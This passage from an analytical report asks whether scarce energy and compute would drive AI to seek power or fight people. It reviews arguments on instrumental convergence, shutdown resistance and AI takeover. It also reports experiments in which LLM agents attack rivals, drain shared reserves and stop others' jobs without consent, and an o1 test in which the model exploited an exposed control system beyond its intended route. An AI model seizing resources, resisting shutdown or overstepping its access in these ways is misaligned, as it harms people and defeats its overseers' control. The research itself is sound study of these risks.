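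One of Thorstad's three objections to Turner and colleagues is that resisting shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. But an AI that resists shutdown is already on the second route to harm, and Thorstad grants that the argument would work if the AI saw disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown. Nobody has shown that an AI would see it that way, and it might find it easier to hide a copy of itself, for example. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that removing human power might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

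His most inventive objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland has more options than the room, so by the theorem most agents would tend to go there. Engineers would then have an easy way to make AI safe, unless a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and stay away. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The objection is a serious problem for using the theorem to forecast what agents will do. It does less damage to Omohundro's informal argument, because the chess robot resists shutdown in order to play chess, which it could not do in Dreamland either.

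Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about an agent's actual goals by counting possible ones. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the many crimes he might have preferred don't make that a matter of luck. Developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards either. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár had tried to address this problem in 2023 by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that a trained agent facing a new situation would still be likely to avoid shutdown. Those goals are more relevant, but the result still depends on how likely training is to produce each one.

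Thorstad concludes that none of the leading arguments he examines establishes the strong claim, but he does not conclude that the claim is false. He is right about the theorems, which leave out too much to predict what a trained system would do. His argument that training will produce enough concern for people relies on much weaker evidence.

### When an agent would seek power by default

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives defenders of premise 2 a more general argument. He imagines an agent about whose goals we know almost nothing. Every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most, and no set of goals is ruled out in advance. The agent prefers some outcomes to others and always chooses whatever gives it the best result on average.

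Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent is more likely to choose an option that leaves it able to do everything another option would, and something extra. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept some risk or loss to do so. More money, energy or compute could expand an agent's abilities in this way. This supports premise 2, though Tarsney admits that treating a resource as useful for every goal is an idealisation.

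Gallow objected that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that even a simple result can be informative, because it implies that agents with very different goals would give something up to gain power. The greater difficulty is that real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices and also predict which of the two such an agent is more likely to make.

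His proof uses an example with ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and dreads one will make the first choice, because a good result is then certain instead of having an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome will make the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is then 25 per cent instead of 11 per cent. So neither choice gives more power by a measure that fits both agents.

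This problem mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would make nearly any goal easier to achieve, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had serious drawbacks. In a world with many competing powers, like the present one, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative. Shulman's comparison of conflict with cooperation supports a similar conclusion, so the second, fourth and fifth premises are most plausible for an AI far stronger than anyone who might oppose it.

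One agent can have power without taking it from another. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so polite that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and will not give way. An AI might also dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about its goals, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. But developers can know something about a system's goals, since they can train it to avoid seeking power. Tarsney takes no view on how well that will work, but notes that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

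### What research on human conflict can test

Most of the five premises do not depend on whether scarcity makes people fight:

| Premise | Does it depend on scarcity? | What research on human conflict can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI's goals reach far | No | Nothing, because this depends on how developers train it |
| 2. More resources help, so it seeks them | No, an unbounded goal is enough | Very little, beyond the fact that people vary in how much they want |
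| 3. Humans hold or need the same resources | It depends on rivalry | Little, because this is mainly about physics and economics |
| 4. Taking beats trading or leaving alone | Partly, because shortage can raise the value of what there is to take | A good deal about bargaining and the costs of seizure |
| 5. The AI can succeed | No | Something about how hard it is to hold what one has seized |

The research on drought has the least bearing on the argument. An AI with a far-reaching goal can have reason to seek more resources without being short of them, so the link between drought and war, which is weak on average, is not evidence for or against premise 2, and would not be even if it were strong.

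Studies of valuable resources bear more directly on premise 4. The Colombian evidence on oil prices suggests that seizing oil becomes more attractive as its value rises, but Meierding's work on oil wars suggests that captured oil is hard to profit from. If a captured data centre or power grid were also hard to profit from, trade would look better to an AI. An AI that did not need human workers, buyers or investors could avoid some of these difficulties, so the evidence against premise 4 is weakest for the very powerful systems that Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind.

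Bargaining theory also applies to the second route, where humans and AI may be unable to trust each other's promises. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has used the theory to ask whether AI and humans would fight. The theory could support or weaken the case for a preventive attack by either side, even if energy and chips were plentiful.

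## Are energy and compute scarce in the way the argument needs?

An AI would compete with people for energy or chips only if it wanted more than the spare supply. Whether that could happen depends on the period. Companies are now building data centres as fast as they can get the equipment. Later, AI and robots might expand industry on Earth far faster than people ever have. Later still, they might build in space, where nearly all the solar system's energy is.

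### Electricity and chips today

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In April 2026 the agency expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030. By November it projected roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

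Using 485 TWh a year means drawing an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), about the output of 55 large nuclear reactors, and 1,000 TWh a year is 114 GW. Changemakr reports that the world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, and the IEA forecasts 33,600 TWh for 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' share would therefore rise from 1.7 to 3 per cent, and they would account for about a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity use. These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that store photographs and run websites, so AI's share is smaller.

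Electricity can be scarce for a company even when the world has plenty, because the company needs it soon and at a particular site. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better equipment and more flexible rules could let grids connect up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports plans for 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of around 50 GW, and names power grids, ahead of chips, as the main bottleneck.

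Some developers are trying to avoid the queue by burning gas on site. For a reliable supply, they have to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they need, and gas turbines are in short supply too. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists transformers, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging (joining processors and memory chips into a single unit) among the bottlenecks. The agency expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

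All of these are shortages of equipment that people know how to make. The market optimists would expect high prices to relieve them, and the IEA thinks that new investment in factories and grids could let data centres grow faster after 2030. But more supply may not end the competition. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet data centres built for AI used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because more people used AI and they used it for video and for long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer. This is relative scarcity, caused for now by growing demand for AI.

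### Who is competing now

Technology companies compete mainly by spending. Five of them invested more than $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that the total will rise by 75 per cent in 2026.

Households compete with data centres through their electricity bills. Where supply is tight, a new data centre can force a utility to build power stations and lines that other customers help pay for. Where there is spare capacity, it can lower prices by spreading the cost of the grid over more sales, according to the IEA. In Georgia, a family has to sell its home to make way for a new transmission line, under a law that lets governments take private property for public use. Data centres will get 70 to 80 per cent of the line's power, according to *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) by The Soufan Center, a research group that studies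 security threats. Homer-Dixon might call this a mild and legal form of resource capture.

Towns and states compete through permits and elections. ACLED, a project that records protest and political violence, counted close to 75 American demonstrations against data centres in the first four months of 2026, over 40 per cent of them in April. Its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) adds that after the city council in Festus, Missouri, approved a data centre, voters removed all four councillors who were up for re-election. New York has since become the first American state to pause permits for the largest data centres, and Amsterdam has banned new ones until at least 2030. Local opposition disrupted 75 American projects in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*.

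A few of these disputes have turned violent. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson and his son were unhurt. Police considered the attack targeted but had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported it. In May a township treasurer in Michigan resigned, citing death threats, while a company was building a disputed data centre there. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports that Amsterdam police arrested 150 to 200 people in November after protesters forced their way into a Microsoft building site. They were protesting against fossil-fuel generators that power data centres.

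A June explosion in Mesa, Arizona, is harder to classify. It damaged an electrical substation that supplies a data centre, and a grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man for allegedly trying to plant a homemade bomb there. *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) gives no motive, so the explosion may have had nothing to do with the data centre.

These reports mention no deaths, which puts the incidents far below UCDP's threshold for armed conflict. Violence is also a small part of the opposition. In a year of monitoring social media, the Soufan Center found hundreds of posts with threatening language, but they were a small fraction of the criticism, and most direct threats were against buildings and equipment. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats to officials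 and arrests at public meetings, so the risk extends beyond the internet.

The people who shot at Gibson's house or broke into the Amsterdam site wanted to stop someone else's project, not to get electricity or chips for themselves. Ordinary theft is closer to the rapacity mechanism, and American thieves now target data-centre building sites for copper and equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *Thieves are targeting AI data center construction sites for copper* (2026). Fighters have also attacked data centres in conflict zones, but that resembles the bombing of desalination plants in Gleick's records, where combatants attacked valuable infrastructure during a war about something else.

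These are all conflicts among humans over AI. They are some evidence that people can turn violent over who bears the burdens of AI, but no evidence about whether an AI would fight people for electricity.

### Could anyone seize compute and keep it?

Compute is as concentrated as oil. By 2027 a rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much peak power as 65 households. It can weigh more than a pick-up truck and gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. A thief can carry off a box of chips, but needs a building with this much power and cooling to use them as their owner did. An army, however, could capture the whole building, as it could an oil terminal.

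A captured data centre would lose value quickly. Oil can be left in the ground for as long as its owner likes, but chips lose value as manufacturers bring out better ones. If a data centre's chips lost half their value every two years, they would be worth an eighth as much after six. To stay ahead, the captor would also need chip factories, which depend on machines, materials and engineers from many countries. A war could easily cut off some of them. Even the electrical parts of a data centre rely on inputs from a few producers, notably in China.

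Compute can also be easier to seize than oil because it can be used remotely. Someone with stolen passwords can run programs on another company's servers without moving a chip or occupying land, which avoids an invader's usual problems, such as wrecked wells and hostile locals. A misaligned AI that wanted more compute would therefore have more use for hacking or fraud than for soldiers. It could also earn or steal money and rent servers, which would attract less attention.

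Compute is harder to keep than to steal, because an owner who notices the theft can change the passwords or cut the power. The hardware also needs constant human work. In an AI data centre, the servers' demand for power can repeatedly swing by more than half their capacity within a second, so people have to maintain the batteries and grid that absorb the swings. People also mine the metals, make the transformers and replace broken parts. An AI that went to war with humanity today would lose the labour and supplies it needs to keep running.

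Premise 4, that an AI would do better by taking resources than by trading for them, is therefore weak under present conditions, at least if taking them means using open force. It would become stronger if robots could run the whole supply chain. It could become stronger before then if one group of people kept supplying the AI with chips and electricity while it helped them against everyone else.

### A fast build-up on Earth

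If robots could build power stations, chip factories and more robots, today's equipment shortages would disappear, and demand could grow until it reached the limits of the planet. How soon that would happen depends on the rate of growth. The table starts from the 114 GW projected for 2030 and assumes that the power used for computing doubles every year after that. In the IEA's projection, the current doubling takes about five years.

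| | Average power | Years of yearly doubling to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2030 | 114 GW | 0 |
| All electricity the world used in 2025 | 3,300 GW | 5 |
| All the energy people now use, in every form | about 20,000 GW | 7 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | about 170 million GW | 21 |
| The Sun's whole output | about 380 million billion GW | 52 |

Nobody knows whether industry could grow this fast, and at a slower rate the same growth would take longer. But any steady doubling goes quickly from a level that people would hardly notice to one that leaves little for them. In the table, computing takes about seven years to go from a few per cent of the world's electricity to more power than people now use for everything.

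Waste heat would become a problem well before sunlight ran out. Earth absorbs about 120 million GW from the Sun. If nuclear or fusion plants released another 1 per cent of that as heat, they would warm the planet more than half as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would. If computing's power use doubled every year, it would reach that level after about 13 years. Solar panels would add less heat, but they would cover land used for farms and houses or needed by wildlife.

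Rivalry between AI and people would be most serious in this period. Both would need the same land, minerals and cooling, and an AI that left people what they need might have to give up a large share of what it could otherwise build. So premise 3, that humans hold or need some of the same resources, looks sound here. The rivalry could arise even without a misaligned AI, because obedient systems working for rich owners could outbid ordinary households for land and power. That conflict would still be between people, and laws and taxes could still settle it.

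### Would a superintelligence spare Earth's sunlight?

Some people who want faster AI development argue that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

His argument begins with how little sunlight Earth gets. The Sun shines in every direction, so at Earth's distance d its light is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πr², where r is its radius. It therefore receives

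πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

of the total. With r = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, that is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving a gap to keep Earth alive would reduce its energy by one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't notice the loss, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand over the money. An AI with no interest in people would close the gap, because even a little more energy would help it achieve its goals.

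### Why trade might not help

An obvious answer is that people could pay for their sunlight, since David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to guarantee that they would have something to sell. Yudkowsky explains the law with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

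The example compares trading with leaving each other alone, and omits the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Suppose an AI could use the sunlight that people live on to make goods worth 100 to it, while people could use the same light to make goods worth 5 to the AI. The AI would gain at most 5 from trade and 100 from taking the light. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived, though many no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their hay.

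He is right that Ricardo's law does not protect people here. It shows that the weaker side can gain from trade, but not that the stronger side gains more from trade than from force. A better economic argument relies on property rights. People might still own shares and land even if nobody needed their labour, as pensioners do now. AI systems that expected newer ones to overtake them might want to keep the rule that the strong don't rob the weak. This incentive is real, but it depends on there being many AI systems that need common rules and find it hard to exclude humans from them. If they could agree to protect one another's property and ignore ours, the incentive would do little to protect us.

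### Why want all of it?

The sunlight argument also assumes that some AI would want all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting this is commercial pressure. If a company built an AI that withdrew to run on one small solar panel and left people alone, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies pay for systems that solve hard problems, and in his view training a system to do so teaches it not to give up. If there were many superintelligences, one with unlimited demands would be enough to use up the light.

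His evidence is a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model's task was to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test had kept the server from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the text.

This is good evidence that training can produce persistence and that a system may use means its developers never planned. It is only weak evidence that a system would seek unlimited resources, because people had given o1 a task with a definite end. Yudkowsky has two further arguments. If training gives an AI a hundred different goals, only one of them has to be unbounded for the AI to seek resources without limit. And a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to do its work is to build another AI that isn't lazy.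 Both are reasons to doubt that modest goals would stay modest, but neither shows how likely training is to produce an unbounded goal.

### How much concern would be enough

The strongest reply uses Yudkowsky's own figure. If sparing Earth means giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy, an AI would have reason to do it even if it gave people only slightly more weight than that. Parents, governments and companies have all spent much larger shares of their income on things they cared about only a little.

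Yudkowsky accepts that an AI with some fondness for people would spare them, but he argues that their survival would then depend on that fondness and hardly at all on the size of the solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 GW, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. He does not think developers can reliably create that fondness with current methods.

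This understates how much size matters. An AI confined to Earth might have to give up half of what it could build to leave people enough room, so only strong concern for them would protect them. If it could use the whole Sun, it would give up almost nothing, and very weak concern could be enough. The 800 GW figure also understates the energy people need to survive on Earth, because crops turn only a small part of sunlight into food. If that part were one in a thousand, feeding everyone would take 800,000 GW of light, about half a per cent of what reaches the planet. People also need air, water and a stable climate.

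The disagreement is then about whether training would leave an AI with even this much concern. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. So a superintelligence with arbitrary tastes would be unlikely to spend anything on people. But if a system learned from human writing and developers trained it to help humans, slight concern for people seems much more likely than slight concern for any other particular thing. It still isn't certain, and nobody can yet measure what a future system would care about.

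The AI would also have to care about humans in the right way. An AI that liked having humans around might keep only a few thousand of them, or change them into something it liked better, as the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model rewrote the region it cared about. Sparing Earth could also mean giving up more resources. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years of Earth, and that one would need this matter to build the largest possible computers. If an AI wanted to take the Sun apart, leaving a gap in its solar collectors would not be enough to spare Earth, and it would have to leave the star burning or light Earth artificially.

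In space, then, users are rivals only in the sense that light used by one is lost to the others. An AI would give up so little by sparing people that their survival would depend almost entirely on its goals and on whether it saw them as a threat. But it would reach this stage only after growing on Earth, where it would give up more by sparing them. A patient AI might still do so even if it cared about people only slightly. If leaving people their land delayed its expansion by ten years, it would lose about two-billionths of the five billion years the Sun has left. But if it were racing other AI systems or governments into space, it could lose everything by waiting ten years, so it would have to care about people a great deal to wait.

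## Experiments with AI agents that share limited resources

No one has yet observed a very powerful AI deciding whether to leave people enough land and sunlight, but researchers can put today's language models in small simulated worlds with a limited resource and record what they do. Each agent reads a text prompt describing its situation and replies with an action, such as catching fish or giving away energy. Researchers can also change the supply while holding everything else constant, which is impossible with a real war.

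*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known early simulation. Five copies of one model share a stock, such as the fish in a lake, and what they leave grows back. Most models took too much and ruined the stock. Even the best one kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs, and groups did much better when the agents could talk. GovSim's agents had no way to attack each other, so the study could not test whether shortage makes them fight.

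### Attacks in a world without energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs gather food on a grid. An agent uses one unit of energy per turn if it stands still and two if it moves, and it dies when it runs out. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt set out these rules but gave the agents no goal, not even survival.

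In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. They ran the test with eight models, then again after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
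| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 83 per cent figure does not establish that shortage caused the attacks, because this test had no version with plentiful energy for comparison. In a separate simulation where energy was available on the map, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. This is consistent with shortage causing attacks, but the two simulations differed in many other ways. Five of the eight models tested under the same shortage never attacked.

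The samples also seem to have been tiny, since all the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the game sentence and in one of six with it. A difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from across a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro always obeyed, even with the poison. The test involved danger rather than shortage, so it is relevant to whether an AI would resist being switched off, but not to whether it would compete for energy.

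### Changing only the supply

The cleanest test of scarcity comes from Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of a model played households that stored solar power and drew on a shared reserve at night. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from it per round. The reserve regrew fastest when it was half full, and the experimenters changed only how fast. The table shows how far below the half-full level the reserve was, on average, over 24 rounds:

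| Most the reserve could regrow per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

Shortage clearly changed the outcome. At the lowest rate, 29 of 30 runs all but emptied the reserve, although the agents could have saved it by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their own power. But shortage may not have made them greedier, since they apparently kept asking for their usual amount after it had become too much. In the first 12 rounds at that rate, their requests averaged about 11 kWh, which is what they needed in every condition but was 1.21 times the most the reserve could regrow.

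Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, but would drain it at 90 per cent. The agents' results resembled those of the less patient users. Selfishness alone does not explain the failure, since more patient selfish users would have preserved the reserve. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent but did not help the other two models. The agents could not talk, trade or attack, so the experiment tested overuse, not conflict.

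Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, varied scarcity in GovSim's fishery, using eight newer models. The five agents together needed 35 fish per round. The lake could sustain a catch of 50 in the plentiful version, 32.5 in the tight version and 28 in the fatal one. Runs lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving in 52.5 per cent of cases in the plentiful version, 5 per cent in the tight version and none in the fatal one.

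In the plentiful version, 72.5 per cent of runs reached the end with at least one agent left, so more than a quarter of groups failed even with enough fish for everyone. The survival rate was still higher than the best model's in 2024, although the rules differ and several of the newer models are small.

Much of the collapse in the fatal version follows from the setup, since 28 fish cannot feed five agents that need seven each. Rehm learned more about behaviour by asking agents to vote on one fixed law that would expel a member. They accepted their own expulsion 4 per cent of the time when fish were plentiful, 8 per cent when supplies were tight and 34 per cent when the shortage was fatal. Shortage therefore made them more willing to sacrifice themselves, but wording had a larger effect. In the fatal version, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91 per cent, and a note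 about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) had five small models earn energy by answering exam questions. With 6 questions on offer instead of 12, the two largest models ran out of energy sooner, but some of the smaller ones did better. The goal the agents were given mattered more than the shortage. Agents told to maximise their own energy never gave any away, while one of those told to maximise the group's energy used about a quarter of its turns to donate. In another test, agents could sabotage a question, at little loss to themselves, so that nobody earned anything from it. Only one agent did so, four times, but that test offered the full 12 questions, so it does not show whether shortage would lead to sabotage.

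Other findings are mixed on whether scarcity makes agents treat one another worse. In *TerraLingua* (2026), among agents with equally long memories, those with plentiful food were more aggressive than those with scarce food, though aggression was rare in both groups. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents low on stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a misleading or otherwise misaligned message. That link was weaker when other AI models judged the messages, and stock levels were not randomly assigned.

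*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the scarce resource was an agent's time. Agents did favours for others in 86 per cent of tasks when they had 15 turns, 43 per cent when they had eight and none when they had four. Shortage made them stop helping, which is very different from making them attack. A single instruction to help where possible raised the rate to 87 per cent, even with four turns.

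### One agent for everyone, or one each

Most of these worlds are games. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used settings closer to office work. Researchers shared a budget of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for compute. Programmers shared the machines that test code before a release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and friends shared a food order or a booking. In each setting, one agent served everybody or each person had a separate agent. The table gives results for two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when the separate agents could send each other messages:

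| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget: share of the best possible result | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible result | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85%, 60% | 70%, 45% |

The clinic figures cover cases in which the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In the group orders, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team did.

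The shortage was the same in both columns, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The number of agents mattered, and so did the way information was divided, since an agent working alone saw every request. But missing information was only part of the problem, because in 80 per cent of the cases of this kind that Opus 5's clinic teams missed, at least one agent had eventually learned every relevant fact.

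Many of the failures came from inaction. As teams sharing the token budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Some agents also took compute from others. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. This is the closest any of these experiments came to a fight over compute. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, perhaps because it freed tokens for more valuable work. Paliskara and colleagues did not vary the size of the shortage in a controlled way, so nobody knows whether a larger budget would have stopped the interference.

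### What reduced the harm

Communication often helped. With the token budget, messages raised the score of Opus 5 teams from 7 to 30 per cent of the best possible result. When Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion phase, the self-interested agents went for the same question 21 times per run, up from 13. But in the clinic, where agents could already read shared notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

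In the token budget experiment, adding an agent to direct the others raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points. In the group orders, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, because the problem was that agents placed orders before reading their messages. When software blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without changes. But Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, found that a dominant agent could ruin a common pool even when the models reasoned accurately about the game.

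Rehm let agents write and vote on their own laws, including catch limits and penalties for overfishing. In the plentiful fishery, this raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In the tight and fatal versions, laws made almost no difference. Agents often proposed expelling members to save the rest, but voted the proposals down. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised survival in the fatal version only from 2.5 to 15 per cent, which could be due to chance. A starting reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5 per cent, nearly always with all five agents still in the group. The fishermen Ostrom studied also made their own rules, but their fishery had enough fish to support them.

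More supply does not always help, though. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that left new capacity idle because too many agents made the same choice. Giving each agent a different number helped them make different choices. For one model, this raised the average from five completed jobs out of eight to more than seven.

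### Are the agents acting out a story?

Novels and films are full of starving survivors who turn on each other, and a model trained on them may be continuing a familiar story. One of Masumori and Ikegami's agents announced its attack with the words "No hard feelings." If the agents are acting out a story, their behaviour should depend heavily on how the situation is described, and the game sentence and Rehm's notes show that it does. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses such agents to study conflict, accepts that their behaviour reflects their training data and prompts, and treats the results as a source of hypotheses rather than a replacement for historical evidence.

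The experimenters also gave the agents much of their motive. Hansen and colleagues told their agents that survival was their main aim, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told theirs to keep their own power on. Masumori and Ikegami set no such goal, but their prompt mentioned death and offered killing as a way to get energy. These experiments can show how agents pursue survival once someone has made it important. They are poor evidence that an AI would come to value survival or resources without being told to, and the argument about power-seeking depends on that claim.

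Results also go out of date quickly, because one model's attack rate is a poor guide to the next model's. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, but GPT-4.1, which the company released five months after that version of GPT-4o, never did.

Masumori and Ikegami have a good reply to the first objection. They think models absorb survival habits from human writing, and that these habits could guide an agent at work as well as in a game. An agent that deletes another agent's computing job does the same damage even if it is only imitating rivals in stories. The token budget experiment supports this reply, because agents interfered with one another without any mention of death. But the reply also implies that behaviour will depend on which habits a situation brings out, so a high attack rate in a survival game doesn't predict how agents will behave in a data centre.

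### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would give agents a realistic job, such as running programs on shared servers, and let them buy, borrow, share or steal computing time. It would vary the supply from ample to far too little while keeping the gain from each theft the same. Otherwise, agents might steal more under scarcity only because they gained more from each theft. At each level of supply, the experiment would also vary the number of agents, whether they could talk, whether anyone enforced the rules, and whether the prompt mentioned survival.

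The main measure should be how often agents take or destroy what belongs to others when they could have traded for it or gone without. Experimenters would need to record this separately from overuse and failure to act. They would also need hundreds of runs per condition, several generations of models, and versions of the scenario that do not resemble a familiar story. If theft rose as supply fell, however the prompt was worded, shortage itself would be the likely cause. If it rose only when the prompt mentioned death, or only when nobody enforced the rules, shortage would matter only under those conditions.

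Another group of agents should have ample computing time and a task with no natural end, such as improving a forecast. If these agents still stole from others, the result would support the power-seeking argument in a way that experiments on shortage cannot.

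## Does evidence about human groups carry over to AI?

A finding about human conflict applies to AI only if the conditions that make it true of people also hold for AI. For example, bad harvests help rebels recruit because farmers need food, which an AI does not need. The table covers whether the condition behind each main mechanism would hold between humans and an AI about as powerful as they are.

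| Mechanism | What makes it work among humans | Would that hold between humans and AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Hardship makes fighters cheaper to hire | Not for the AI itself, but it would for people the AI hired |
| Seizable prizes | The attacker can hold the prize and profit from it | Only partly while data centres need human workers and suppliers |
| Private information | Each side can misjudge the other and has reason to bluff | Yes, probably more than among humans |
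| Shifting power | One side is gaining strength and cannot bind itself not to use it | Yes, and the shift could be much faster |
| Institutions | Somebody can detect and punish cheating, and no party can overthrow the court | Only while humans can monitor AI and enforce the law against it |
| Trade | Each side offers something the other cannot easily copy or seize | For as long as AI needs something from people |

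Lost income explains much of the link between drought, crop prices and violence, but this explanation applies least well to AI. An AI has no family to feed, and it can run more copies of itself instead of recruiting. But an AI with money could still hire people, and hiring them would cost less in a slump, as it did for Colombia's armed groups when coffee prices fell.

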